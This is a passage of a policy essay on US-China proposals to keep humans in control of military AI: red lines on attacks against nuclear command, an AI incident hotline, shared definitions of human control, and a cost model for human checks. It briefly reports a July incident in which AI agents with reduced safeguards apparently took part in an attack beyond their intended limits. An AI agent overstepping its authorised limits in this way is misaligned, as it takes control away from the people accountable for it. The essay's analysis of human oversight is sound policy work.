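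Jiang reported that some Chinese experts see a promise never to use nuclear weapons first as a way to relieve time pressure and reduce the risk from AI at its root. But such a promise doesn't rule out launching on warning, so the relief comes from having forces that can survive an attack and planning to wait before retaliating.

Beliefs about AI can make waiting feel more dangerous than it is. Shanahan worries about AI that finds submarines and mobile launchers, but James Fearon, a political scientist cited by Rendall and colleagues, thinks countermeasures could defeat even a very advanced system. Even if Fearon is right, the danger may still be real, since a leader who wrongly fears losing the country's deterrent could act as hastily as one whose fear is justified.

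### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Jiang each proposed limits on military AI for the United States and China. Both take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, and Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents both perspectives. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report, describes the proposals and says neither government had publicly endorsed them.

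Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or on strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems on its own. He would also protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare.

These red lines address the problem of small choices well because they cover only a few very dangerous actions and leave agents free to do the rest at machine speed. A government could follow Sisson's rule without its rival's cooperation, and would have good reason to, since nobody benefits from accidentally attacking a nuclear command system.

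The rule would do less to reassure the country under attack. Sisson's wording restricts who may start an attack on nuclear command, but a human could still order one, and a deliberate attack is more alarming than an accidental one. In a paper from May, Jiang went further and proposed that the two countries explore a commitment not to attack the AI systems in each other's nuclear command at all. He acknowledged that this would be difficult in practice because nuclear command may run through civilian and dual-use equipment. An agent, or the person directing it, could break the commitment without realising it.

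A promise that humans start all such attacks could even backfire after an accident. The victim would have more reason to assume that somebody had ordered the attack, and the government responsible could not explain that nobody had without admitting that it broke its promise. It would need a reason to believe that telling the truth was safer than staying silent.

Jiang also called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words for very different amounts of machine autonomy. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included the agreement. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) The agreement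 shows why a shared definition is needed, since "involved" could describe a person who only glances at a screen once a day.

The five conditions would make a more testable definition. Officials could state how long a person has before an agent acts, which source of evidence the agent doesn't control, and what happens if the person says no or says nothing. They could compare these answers without revealing how the weapons work, though checking whether the answers were true would still be hard.

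The third proposal, a military hotline for AI incidents, would let one government tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The two governments agreed that September to create an incident channel, though their statements use different terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council on "AI incidents". On 11 November, *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, relayed Bessent's statement that the two countries were still setting up the channel.

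A hotline helps only if the other side answers. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, doubts the value of the existing military hotline. Chinese officials did not take American calls about the spy balloon in February 2023. Freeman wrote that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate until the top leadership has agreed on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

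The caller also needs to know what happened. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The July attack suggests that even a reporting law might not be enough. If someone had asked OpenAI on 14 July whether its agents were responsible, it might honestly have answered that it had no reason to think so, and a mistaken denial could do more harm than no answer.

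A hotline would therefore help most when an incident unfolds over days and a government can safely wait for an answer. It is too slow for an automated exchange that lasts seconds. In May, Jiang suggested that the two countries investigate accidents jointly, perhaps along the lines of aviation inquiries. That might be more useful after such an exchange, if neither side had already retaliated.

### Does human speed lose the contest?

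Many officials think slowing down to let people check would let a faster rival win. Brandon Pugh, the US Army's principal cyber adviser, told a conference in October 2026, "We can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears." Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to decide and act before its adversaries do. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* criticises a vision of war in which human involvement becomes "not just optional, but marginal".

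The answer can differ from one action to the next. Let *e* be the chance that an action is a mistake a person would catch, *H* the harm from that mistake, and *L* the loss from the time the check takes. A human check is worth having when:

*e* × *H* > *L*

The figures below are invented and in arbitrary units, with the same cost of delay in both rows.

| Action | *e* | *H* | *e* × *H* | *L* | Better choice |
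|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block suspicious traffic at home | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 10 | Machine speed |
| Attack a rival's nuclear command | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 | Human check |

The view that a side deciding at human speed loses would be right about the second row only if delay did a hundred times as much harm. That could happen if a country planned to disable enemy missiles just before launch. Jiang described this American strategy, known as "left of launch", as one reason for Chinese concern about American cyber operations. Minutes would matter in such an attack, but the chance of a mistake would also rise, because the decision would rest on a warning that missiles were about to fly. A false alarm could lead one country to attack the nuclear command of another that had no intention of firing.

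The case for speed holds only if early losses are permanent, agents rarely make grave mistakes, and nobody can identify the dangerous actions beforehand. If people can identify those actions, they can check them and let machines handle the rest. The case for human checks holds only if a country can recover from its losses and the dangerous actions are few enough for people to consider properly.

The July incident is a reason not to trust AI agents to stay within their limits, though OpenAI says the agents involved had reduced safeguards. No state is publicly known to have lost a cyber contest because it waited for a person to approve an attack, but that may only be because such contests are new or secret. Liao, who favours clear limits, said analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war.

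The argument from competition is strongest for defence at home, where the proposed red lines would allow machine speed anyway. It is a weak reason to let software start attacks on nuclear command, because attacking faster than a rival protects nothing unless the attack prevents a launch. A wider slowdown is different because each side would want to know that the other was slowing down too. The head of UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, told the South China Morning Post in July that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. He suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define and the United States and China would discuss. Without something like the neutron measurements, neither country could be sure that the other had not crossed those thresholds.
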